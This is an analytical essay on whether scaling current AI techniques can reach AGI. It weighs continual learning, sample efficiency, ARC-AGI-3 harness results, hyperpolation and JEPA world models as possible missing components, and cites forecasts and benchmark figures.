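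Aschenbrenner named three limitations that still needed fixing. Models could not think about a problem for long, could not use a computer the way an office worker does, and lacked the background that a new employee picks up in the first weeks of a job. With those fixed, he expected something like a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027.

He was proved right about long thinking when OpenAI introduced o1 about three months later. Computer use has also improved a great deal, and agents now write and run code, search the web and work on a task for hours. Supplying the background a new employee picks up has been harder. Developers have given models longer inputs and stored notes, but the dispute about continual learning is over whether these can replace lasting learning on the job.

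If unhobbling works, ability should rise even when the base model hardly changes, and OpenAI's loss figures allow a rough test of this. Mowshowitz points out that on OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 has about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, although it is nearly three years newer. METR puts the time horizon of the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2, at 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase with an apparently similar base. The two models may differ in ways that this measure of loss misses, but it is difficult to explain so large an increase without attributing most of it to what happened after pretraining.

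Pachocki takes a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he describes the many other techniques in AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka likewise says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

But the word "unhobbling" makes the premise a little too easy to defend, because supporters can describe any failure as a handicap that someone will soon remove. That description implies that the ability is already in the model, which researchers can test by keeping the base model fixed and changing the training and software around it. A hobbled ability should then appear. An ability that is still absent after several rounds of these changes, and in larger base models as well, is a better candidate for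 a missing component.

Past unhobbling also relied on easy ways to measure success. Human ratings guided the training that turned base models into chatbots, and automatic checks guided the training of reasoning models. Increasingly, the remaining faults are harder to score, such as poor judgment in choosing a research direction that may take years to produce results. The record so far is therefore good evidence that developers can fix whatever they can score, but much weaker evidence that they can fix the rest.

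### If something is missing, how soon would someone find it?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that AGI could still arrive soon even if language models can never be AGI.

The estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. Applied to the wait for a new paradigm, it amounts to

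P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

where a is the number of years since the last one. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years. Setting the probability to three quarters gives t = a/3, so there is a 25% chance of such an advance within three years. Modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, gives a median of sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. That is roughly when believers in language models expect AGI anyway.

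The same formula also gives the chance of a long wait, which the post leaves out. Setting the probability to one quarter gives t = 3a, so there is a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance like the transformer and more than 48 for one like deep learning. Alexander's list of landmarks has a gap of 43 years, from the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010. Alexander replies that AI now has far more researchers, and will soon have AI systems helping them, so progress should be faster than Lindy's law predicts. That is reasonable, but the estimate then rests on the number of researchers, which Lindy's law does not take into account.

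The next major advance may also not be the one that supplies a missing component nobody can yet describe. Alexander's list includes chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning at run time in 2024, but most skeptics who thought something was missing in 2021 still think so.

Alexander also argues that the laboratories have little reason to gamble on a new paradigm as long as scaling works. If scaling stalled, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while they tried existing proposals, after which scaling would resume. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the laboratories already have the hardware. This is a good reason to think that a working idea would spread fast, but it gives little support to the view that one of the existing proposals will work. For that, Alexander needs a version of the ideas claim,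 that the missing piece is already in print or close to it.

Enabling current models to learn continually may also take more than adding a component. In the replies on Astral Codex Ten, one reader cites AI researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that reinforcement learning cannot turn a system trained by imitation into a continual learner. If a model has to learn differently from the start, laboratories would keep their chips but might have to replace much of their training process.

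AI systems could shorten the search. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR concluded progress there was about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

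Even if the estimate is right, it concerns progress with current techniques. Speeding up experiments, code and training runs is different from thinking of a new paradigm, which takes the kind of judgment that AI systems were weak at in METR's other tests. But people can check some proposals with little compute by training a small model and seeing whether it learns from less data. AI systems could then try thousands of ideas without being good at judging which are promising. This would work only if the new method already showed its advantage at small scale. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks would have failed such a test for years, because small models solved too few problems to learn from.

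Anyone who falls back on saying that AGI needs a new paradigm, but that we will find it soon, has replaced the scaling claim with a forecast. This doesn't undermine Alexander's argument, which is directed at the inference from "language models can't be AGI" to "AGI is far off." But it is a problem for someone who asserts that the pieces already exist and then retreats to this premise when pressed, because a paradigm we have yet to find is a missing piece.

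In a version of the fallback that keeps more of the original claim, systems built with current techniques might invent the missing component themselves. Current techniques would then be enough to lead to AGI, even though AGI itself would also need that component. But this requires current systems to become good at open-ended research, which depends on the gains spreading beyond checkable tasks. People who doubt that the gains will spread have no reason to accept this version.

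### What researchers believe

Most AI researchers seem to have rejected the scaling claim, at least in early 2025. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The result is now mostly of historical interest, because the panel published it in March 2025, when the longest time horizon was about an hour and AI had not yet produced any of the proofs described above. The question was also ambiguous. A respondent who pictured larger pretraining runs and one who pictured everything developers might add to a language model over ten years could agree about the facts and still give opposite answers. Most respondents also worked in universities, where few people can see what the largest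 laboratories have not released. This may have made them too skeptical, although they also had less money at stake.

Some forecasters, however, have since shortened their timelines considerably. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all came to expect that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Previously, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They are a small group who already took short timelines seriously, so their new forecasts can't replace a new survey of the field.

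## Whether continual learning is a missing piece

*Are we in a continual learning overhang?* observes that researchers often put continual learning first when asked what AGI still lacks. *Continual learning* is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier skills. For example, a new employee makes fewer mistakes on invoices after a few months of practice and still remembers how to write an email. A language model with frozen weights does not change, however much it is used.

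*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a benchmark of professional work, writes one step of learning as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them, e for new experience, and U for the rule that turns experience into changes. A long context window holds a lot of text during one session, but when the session ends, θ and s are as they were before. Stored notes change only s. Periodic retraining does change θ, but developers carry it out on their own schedule with data from many users, and the deployed system stays the same between releases. Weight updates at run time change θ while the system is working.

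Steven Byrnes and the computer scientist Richard Sutton would count only weight updates as real learning. Under the definition above, notes also count if the improvement lasts. This is partly a disagreement about the word "learning". The important question for AGI is whether notes and retraining can do the job of continual weight updates.

### Why networks forget

The obvious approach, continuing to train a model after its release, can cause *catastrophic forgetting*. Researchers found in 1989 that when a network learns one task and then another, the second round of training can overwrite what it learned from the first.

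Suppose a model predicts delivery times in days by adding two weights, a for every order and b only for foreign orders. It trains first on foreign orders, which take 10 days. Starting from zero, training raises both weights equally and stops at a = 5 and b = 5. Then the model trains only on domestic orders, which take 2 days. It predicts 5, so training lowers a to 2. b stays at 5 because domestic predictions don't use it. The model now predicts 2 + 5 = 7 days for a foreign order, although it correctly predicted 10 before.

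The model could have fit both facts, since a = 2 and b = 8 matches them perfectly. It forgot because nothing in the new data pushed b upward. Mixing foreign orders into the later training would fix this, but a language model has billions of shared weights, and nobody can list everything the old data taught it. Freezing a would protect the old skill, but then the model could never learn about domestic orders. Researchers call this trade-off the *stability–plasticity dilemma*.

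### Four routes and where they break

**In-context learning** does not change the model's weights. The model reads earlier attempts, corrections and documents as part of its input, and they influence each new token. This method needs very few examples but uses a lot of memory. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, host Dwarkesh Patel gives figures for the open model Llama 3 70B. The model needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much as its weights hold per token of training text. Five million tokens, roughly what a talkative person says in six months, would take 1.6 terabytes, or eleven times the size of the model. Newer designs compress this memory, but models also tend to get worse as their context fills up.

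Context works well over shorter periods. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 109 tasks in four settings, such as a single code repository and a single database. The model made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn from them, so any gain came from earlier tasks. Putting its own past attempts in context raised its success rate from 28.8% without learning to 49.4%. It also looked things up less often, which saved effort, but it frequently skipped inspecting and checking the current task. No setting had more than 44 tasks, so the study covered far less than six months in a job.

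**External memory** means the current recipe's stored notes, usually with a search that picks out those that seem relevant to each new task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that such a memory can avoid the stability–plasticity dilemma without continuously changing the weights, provided the agent also learns how to manage its notes.

There is decent evidence that agents can improve on the job by adding to a stored memory. In *Learning on the Job*, an agent built on the model Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often with a growing memory as with a fixed set of documents, and agents with memory solved 22 of 84 tasks that agents had previously failed. The stored notes also helped a different model, so an organization could share one agent's experience with all its other agents.

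But notes can fail. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a shared memory can put a repair rule that an agent learned from one kind of bug into its instructions for another kind. Summaries also leave things out. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel complains that the coding agent Claude Code would often undo an optimization they had worked out together because the session summary had left out the reason for it.

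*Continual Learning Exam* tests this route on a larger scale. Its 120 tasks come from 89 professional roles, and each task has five levels that build on one another. All 17 systems kept their weights frozen and carried stored material forward. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the levels and completing all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Letting systems revise their work after feedback added a median of 5.3 percentage points. These results would be poor for an employee, but they don't measure learning alone. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, so one that lacks the skill for level one never gets the chance to show that it can learn.

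**Weight updates at run time** take three steps. The agent works, something turns the session into training data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. Often it adjusts only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the original ones alone. One promising method is *self-distillation*, which trains the model to give the same answers without the session's context as it gives with it. In symbols, training reduces

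D( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | c, x) )

where x is the task, c is what the model picked up during the session, and D measures how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities are. Patel likes this method because it needs no automatic grader and gives the model a signal at every token, instead of one reward at the end.

The results so far are modest. When Mirtaheri and colleagues combined their best in-context method with reinforcement learning on an adapter, the success rate rose from 49.4% to 51.6%, and the agent went back to checking its work more often. A form of self-distillation had mixed effects. Neither kind of weight update alone did as well as context alone. The model had only 9 billion weights, so larger models might behave differently. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite another comparison, on a different kind of task, in which weight updates did better.

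One user's corrections are also too few for this kind of training. The code editor Cursor does update its autocomplete model from use, but the model doesn't learn one programmer's habits. Patel points out that it learns the same thing from more than 400 million requests a day. Security is another problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist if it updated itself after every piece of feedback.

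**Architectures with several update speeds** are designed to prevent forgetting. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, proposed a network whose blocks update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt to the current text, while slow blocks store knowledge that should last. The team tested the idea on models far smaller than the leading ones.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed apply this idea to individual weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable." His cure gives each weight its own learned step size, so most weights barely change when a new example comes in. It also keeps adding units with random weights, and training makes use of the helpful ones. In the delivery example, a and b would stay near 5 and a new weight for domestic orders only would settle at −3, so the model would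 get both kinds of order right.

Javed says developers would have to train a new foundation model from the start to use these algorithms, because the step sizes have to develop along with the knowledge. Genewein and colleagues class continual learning as an evolution of the current paradigm, but if Javed is right, it would be closer to a paradigm shift. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. They have not yet shown that their method works at the scale of a leading language model.

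### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Byrnes offers a reason to think that the first two routes can't be enough. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines a transformer that trains by watching another program learn the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. Developers then freeze the transformer and let it play. Would it keep getting better, as the program it watched would? Byrnes thinks not, and his argument has roughly four premises:

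1. Real continual learning is a long chain of changes, in which each builds on the ones before. Nobody understands eigenvectors without first understanding matrices.
2. Once training by imitation ends, the weights stay fixed, so any further learning has to take place in the model's temporary activity.
3. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so it can work through only a short chain of unfamiliar ideas.
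4. Writing notes does not lengthen that chain, because the same frozen network has to make sense of the notes afresh for every token.

If all four are true, a model that has imitated learners has not thereby become one.

Byrnes also proposes training a language model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books, while a person could after weeks of study, because studying would change her brain. Nobody has run this experiment.

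The fourth premise is the most doubtful. As one commenter points out, whatever the last layer computes can go back to the first layer as text. A clever model could write itself an explanation that its early layers absorb quickly, then build on it. Byrnes answers that the textbooks are already full of explanations, and that the model's notes only make the textbook longer. The commenter replies that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to itself and to detect when one isn't working. Neither has evidence that settles the matter. Reasoning models do use text to carry out far more steps than they have layers, but mostly with concepts already in their weights.

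Another commenter thinks the argument is specifically about transformers. A *recurrent* network carries an internal state from one step to the next, which removes the limit in the third premise. A third reader trained a small recurrent network on runs of 50 steps to imitate a simple method for choosing among slot machines, and reported that it kept learning up to step 100. This is a toy case, but it counts against the claim in the title if that claim covers every kind of network. Byrnes accepts that a huge recurrent network could imitate a learning algorithm in principle, but he doesn't believe anyone could train or run one in practice.

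The last three premises apply to any frozen transformer, however its developers trained it. They therefore still hold against the common objection that today's models are not pure imitators because they also go through reinforcement learning. That training does affect how capable the models are when developers freeze them, but it helps with the last three premises only if it teaches a model to learn better within its context. It plausibly does, because longer training tasks reward a model for learning during the task.

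The argument also has a large gap, because Byrnes says it does not cover systems in which ordinary software collects a model's experience and retrains the model every night. He says the continual learning in such systems would come from the retraining code. He separately believes that language models could never feed useful new concepts back into their own weights without outside help. That belief is the one that would make continual learning a missing component, but the four premises do not establish it. As evidence, he mentions that mathematicians had not seen models invent useful conceptual frameworks. The proofs of late 2026 weaken that evidence, though a proof does not always need a new concept.

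### On-the-job learning and Sutton's objection

In a June 2025 essay, Patel wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show, and rated them five out of ten at jobs like picking clips. His human editors became more useful because they noticed small things and thought about what his audience liked, but he could not give a model feedback that it would retain. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. He concluded that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a person would.

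Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the gap is one of degree. He argued that people mostly learn on the job by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He also thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, though no company had yet made this easy to use. He thought the labs had neglected the problem because they had cheaper ways to improve their models. On this account, the obstacle is cost and priorities rather than a missing component.

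Greenblatt added that for most useful tasks in 2025, something other than learning held AI back, since agents could not yet match a programmer given three hours. This reply is much weaker now that METR's time horizons are far longer than three hours. As other weaknesses shrink, the inability to build up experience is more likely to be what keeps an agent from holding a job.

In December 2025, laboratories were paying for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reproduces Patel's argument that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But even if a model could learn Excel at work, it would be cheaper to release it with Excel already learned, because a single round of training serves every copy.

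Retraining could also become frequent enough to look continual. In a reply to the June essay, Kokotajlo expected companies to add weekly and eventually daily fine-tuning runs, with more and more data from real work. He gave even odds of humanlike learning on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected AI programmers to speed up the research. Patel himself now sketches a similar process for the end of 2027, in which an AI works with you for a week, you give it a thumbs up, and the base model absorbs what it learned.

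Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, objects more fundamentally to how language models learn. He told Patel in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*) that they learn what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an intelligent agent learns what will happen if it acts. He argues that without a goal, no response is right or wrong, so the model has nothing to learn from once it is in use. He also thinks the world is far too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so an agent has to learn about its own clients and colleagues by dealing with them.

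The part about goals fits base models much better than models trained with the current recipe. Patel pointed out that a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad had been given the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because the consequences of a step follow from rules, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned. That distinction is reasonable, but agents now also train on tasks where they run code and see what it does.

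The part about the big world is harder to answer. Patel largely accepts it but disagrees about where to begin. In a later reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were essential for getting started. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

### Ten corrections or a thousand

Greenblatt expects AI to make up for slow learning partly through a strategy of "learn once deploy many." A small calculation shows when that works. Suppose a person needs 10 corrections to learn an office task and an AI needs 1,000. If N people have to learn the task, they need 10 × N corrections between them. The AI needs 1,000 in total, because its developer can copy the result to every instance. The two are equal when

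10 × N = 1,000, so N = 100

Above a hundred workers, the AI needs less teaching overall. N includes replacements, so a task with high staff turnover gets there sooner.

If the task comes up once a day and each attempt yields one correction, a person learns it in ten working days. A single AI would take about four years. A hundred instances that pool their corrections would take ten working days, and a thousand would take one. If the task changes every 20 working days, at least 50 instances have to pool their corrections just to learn it by the time it changes.

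All this assumes that the task is identical everywhere. Now let q be the share of the lesson that is specific to each office, such as which manager wants to see which invoices. Copying doesn't help with that part, so the AI needs

1,000 × (1 − q) + 1,000 × q × N

corrections. With q at half a percent, the break-even point rises from 100 workers to 199. At 1% or more, the AI never catches up, because the local part alone costs it at least 10 corrections per office, as many as a person needs for the whole task. In general, a learner that is 100 times slower can rely on copying only if less than a hundredth of the lesson is local.

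Notes can change this. Suppose a fifth of the lesson is local, and notes let the AI learn that part from 6 corrections per office instead of 200. The AI then needs 800 + 6 × N corrections and breaks even at 200 workers, even though it needs three times as many corrections for the local part as a person, who would need only 2.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much of what a worker learns is the same across workplaces. Where most of it is common to thousands of offices, as with tax rules or standard software, training an AI slowly and copying it is enough. Patel's video editor is at the other extreme, because nearly everything that matters in the job is specific to one show. Sutton agrees that copying would be a huge saving, but his big-world view implies that the part specific to each workplace is large. Current training needs many examples, but an AI needs to learn that part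 roughly as efficiently as a person does, whether it keeps what it learns in its context, in notes or in its weights.

### What would close the gap

Most benchmarks could not detect continual learning. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complains in a talk that researchers discuss how smart agents are but hardly ever how much they learn. Asawa and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that compares an agent that has accumulated experience with the same model without that experience. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues likewise want evaluators to follow a system as it changes after release instead of testing it once.

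A convincing trial would put one AI system into several dozen ordinary jobs for six months, alongside new human employees who receive the same feedback. Engineers would not be allowed to build practice tasks for any particular job. Each month, the researchers would give new tasks from that job to the AI, to an untouched copy of it, and to the employee. The gap would be closed if the AI's lead over its untouched copy kept growing about as fast as the employee improved, at a cost employers would pay, and if the AI could still do everything it could on the first day.

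The winning system's design would then show whether a component had been missing. Continual learning would prove to have been an engineering problem if notes, long contexts and nightly fine-tuning were enough, but Sutton and Javed would be right if the system needed a new kind of network, trained from the start to keep learning. The linear algebra experiment is still the better test of Byrnes's stronger claim, since a model could do well in most office jobs without ever having to master a new field.

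## Learning from little data, world models and robotics as missing pieces

A system that never forgot anything could still fall short of AGI if it needed a thousand examples to learn each skill. *Sample efficiency*, or how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill, is therefore a separate candidate for a missing piece. Researchers also name a model of how the world responds to actions and the ability to control a body.

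### Learning a new game from scratch

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, built sample efficiency into the definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill alone is a poor measure, because developers can buy it with enough practice data or program it in by hand. What matters is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and the knowledge it started with. Without its weights, his formula is roughly

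intelligence = average over tasks of D / (P + E)

where D is how far a task goes beyond what the system was prepared for, P is its relevant built-in knowledge, and E is its relevant experience. Suppose two people with the same background reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

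The formula is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear how much of the model's pretraining should count toward E, or how much of human evolution should count toward P. The ARC-AGI tests are meant to avoid this problem by using puzzles that require only "core knowledge," such as counting and the idea that objects persist.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a player has to explore, work out the goal, model how the game behaves, and plan. The score depends on both finishing and the number of actions used. ARC Prize first tested about 500 members of the public, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

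Earlier models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that kept its reasoning between requests. With the second harness and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

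This is strong evidence that the current approach can learn some unfamiliar tasks from as little experience as a person needs. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and points out that the games are deterministic, with a narrow format and fixed goals. The action count also starts when the model first plays a game, so it excludes any practice during training, which might have included similar games. If that practice counted as experience, Astra could still do badly on Chollet's formula.

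If AGI means matching a typical person, though, a finished system that can do what a typical person can do qualifies, even if its developers needed far more text than anyone could read to train it. Inefficient training is an obstacle only where there is too little data to make up for it, which may be the case for physical work.

### Does the harness count as a component?

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% started an argument about what the test had measured. The title of a Next Web article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, states one side.

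In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the opposite case about an earlier model. It explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Every game has been solved by at least one person, but a typical person does not solve them all.

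A harness that contained the rules of the games or a hand-written solver would count against a model, because programmers would have done part of the thinking. Keeping a model's reasoning and summarizing a long session give it no information about any game, and OpenAI uses both settings in its ordinary products. A person who forgot the reason for each move after making it would also play badly. Ordinary engineering supplied this kind of memory, so it was not a missing component.

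ARC Prize's figures suggest that memory within a game was the main problem. With reasoning effort set to "none," Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the other one. The effect extends beyond OpenAI's models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.16% to 99.95% with its software, though this result deserves some caution because the company was testing its own product.

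ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with those notes. Astra's 62.7% shows that the model is only moderately good at deciding what to write down, a weakness that also affects agents relying on notes between sessions.

### Generalizing into a new dimension

A system could learn new games quickly just by recombining familiar ideas. Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) describes a harder kind of generalization, *hyperpolation*. If all the data points lie along a line, interpolation estimates values between them, and extrapolation estimates values farther along the line. Hyperpolation estimates values off the line, in a direction in which the data never varied.

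More exactly, interpolation stays within the *convex hull* of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points. Extrapolation leaves the hull but stays in the smallest flat space that contains all the data, such as a line or a plane. Hyperpolation goes outside that flat space too.

This sounds impossible, but Ord gives an example. Suppose that scientists measure the height of a surface only along the line y = 20, and find that it fits

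h = cos(√(x² + 400))

The 400 looks arbitrary until someone notices that it is 20². Replacing it with y² gives

h = cos(√(x² + y²))

which describes circular ripples spreading from a central point. The full pattern is simpler than the slice, and it makes predictions away from the line. The point (7, 24) is at a distance of √(49 + 576) = 25 from the center. So is the point (15, 20), which is on the line, so the height at (7, 24) should be the same. Infinitely many other surfaces fit the data equally well, and the only reason to prefer this one is its simplicity.

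Ord suggested that AI systems lacked fundamental creativity because they were poor at hyperpolation. As suggestive evidence, he noted that foundation models had apparently not produced any new results in math or science. That evidence no longer holds, because models have since produced the proofs of 2026. Genewein and colleagues also list faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

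It is harder to say whether these results required hyperpolation. The strict definition doesn't help, because n + 1 points are usually enough to span a space of n dimensions, so a large dataset leaves nothing outside its span. Ord therefore extends the idea to leaving the curved surface that real data tends to lie on or near, but nobody knows how to draw that surface for mathematical ideas. The line between interpolation and extrapolation has a similar problem. In high dimensions, new examples fall outside the convex hull of the training data, so *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) disputes the common belief that the best models work by interpolating.

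Ord's account of evolution is more useful here. Evolution needed mutation to produce organisms unlike any before them, and the environment to determine which ones were any good. For the AI systems that proved theorems in 2026, a proof checker filled the environment's role. Their success is therefore only weak evidence that they can recognize a good idea in unfamiliar territory by themselves, which Ord thinks is the hard part.

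Ord also mentions models that turn a photograph into a short video. This is hyperpolation, because a single photograph contains no variation in time. The models do it well, but they learned from many examples of photographs and what happened next. Current methods can therefore learn a particular kind of hyperpolation when examples exist. Researchers could test fairly easily whether models can hyperpolate in general, by giving models and people the same unfamiliar curves and comparing their guesses. *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning* (Lucas, Sterling and Kemp, 2012) describes a study of what seems to be the same task in people. For now, difficulty with hyperpolation is a plausible weakness of current models, but nobody has shown that current methods can't fix it.

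### Hassabis's list

Demis Hassabis sets a more concrete standard for invention. In a January 2025 interview, he asked whether an AI could invent Go, as opposed to playing it, or arrive at relativity from the information Einstein had. He thought the systems of the time were far from that. He also listed reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory as missing, and complained that models were very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. He still expected AGI in three to five years, so he evidently thought researchers would close these gaps quickly.

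Parts of the list are outdated. The proofs of 2026 make it hard to argue that reasoning is missing. Agents also plan software projects that would take a person many hours, which requires breaking a goal into smaller ones. Researchers still dispute whether long-term memory is missing, as part of the debate over continual learning. AI systems' abilities also remain uneven, as METR's tests of judgment showed.

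Solving the Navier–Stokes problem would not meet the standard for invention either, because someone else had posed the problem. Solving it is closer to winning at Go than to inventing Go. But that standard is very high for AGI, since a typical person could not have discovered relativity. A system that never met it could still be an AGI, though hardly a superintelligence.

### LeCun's case for predicting in an abstract space

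In planning, a *world model* is a learned model of how an environment changes, which an agent can use to predict and compare the results of possible actions. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, left Meta to build such models at a startup called Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). He considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) grants that models trained to generate their data have been astonishingly successful with language. But data from cameras and other sensors is continuous, noisy and largely unpredictable. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, because there are only about 100,000. A gray image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256^4096 possible versions, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. Most of the differences between these versions don't matter.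 A driver needs to know that the car ahead is braking, but not how each leaf beside the road will move.

LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. It turns each observation into a short list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and predicts the next embedding instead of the next image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a simple version that LeCun helped develop. It trains on recorded video together with the actions taken, and it needs no rewards or labels:

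1. An encoder turns the current frame into an embedding zₜ.
2. A predictor takes zₜ and the action aₜ and outputs a guess, ẑₜ₊₁, for the next embedding.
3. The encoder turns the actual next frame into zₜ₊₁, and training reduces the distance between the two.

By itself, this has a trivial solution. If the encoder turned every frame into the same numbers, every prediction would be perfect and the model would know nothing. Researchers call this *collapse*. Maes and colleagues prevent it with a second term:

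loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × R(Z)

R measures how far the spread of the embeddings Z of many frames is from a bell curve along each of 1,024 random directions. Identical embeddings have no spread, so collapse now carries a large penalty. The constant λ sets the weight of R.

To plan, the system encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It tries random sequences of actions inside the model and keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Then it generates similar sequences and repeats the process. It carries out only the first few actions before it takes a new image and plans again, because prediction errors build up.

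Leaving out visual detail makes planning much faster, though still far too slow for a robot to catch a falling glass. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a similar system that generates pixels.

### The latest results

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) stacks several of these models. Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below and gives it subgoals. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot crossed a maze 18% of the time with a single level and 73% of the time with three, which also used less computation for planning. The top level kept information about the robot's location in the maze but not its leg positions, so it could plan a route without planning every footstep. The leg positions were lost because they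 were unpredictable over longer periods, without anyone specifying which details to drop.

This is the hierarchical planning on Hassabis's list, in a small and favorable setting. In tasks that involved moving objects with a simulated arm or pusher, fast and slow changes were harder to separate, and the upper levels discarded little. On one such task, a third level made planning worse, probably because the recordings were too short to train it properly. With video from real robots, Zhang and colleagues tested the plans only against recordings. Planning also required a slow search at each level. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces that search with a single pass that proposes candidate plans.

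In *RoboJEPA*, a project at Meta, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tried a much larger version on real hardware. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robots. Prediction error followed a scaling law, and a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two larger models. In simulation, skills also appeared in a sensible order as training computation grew. Models first learned to reach for a position, then to hold an object while moving, then to go around an obstacle, and finally to push an object toward a target.

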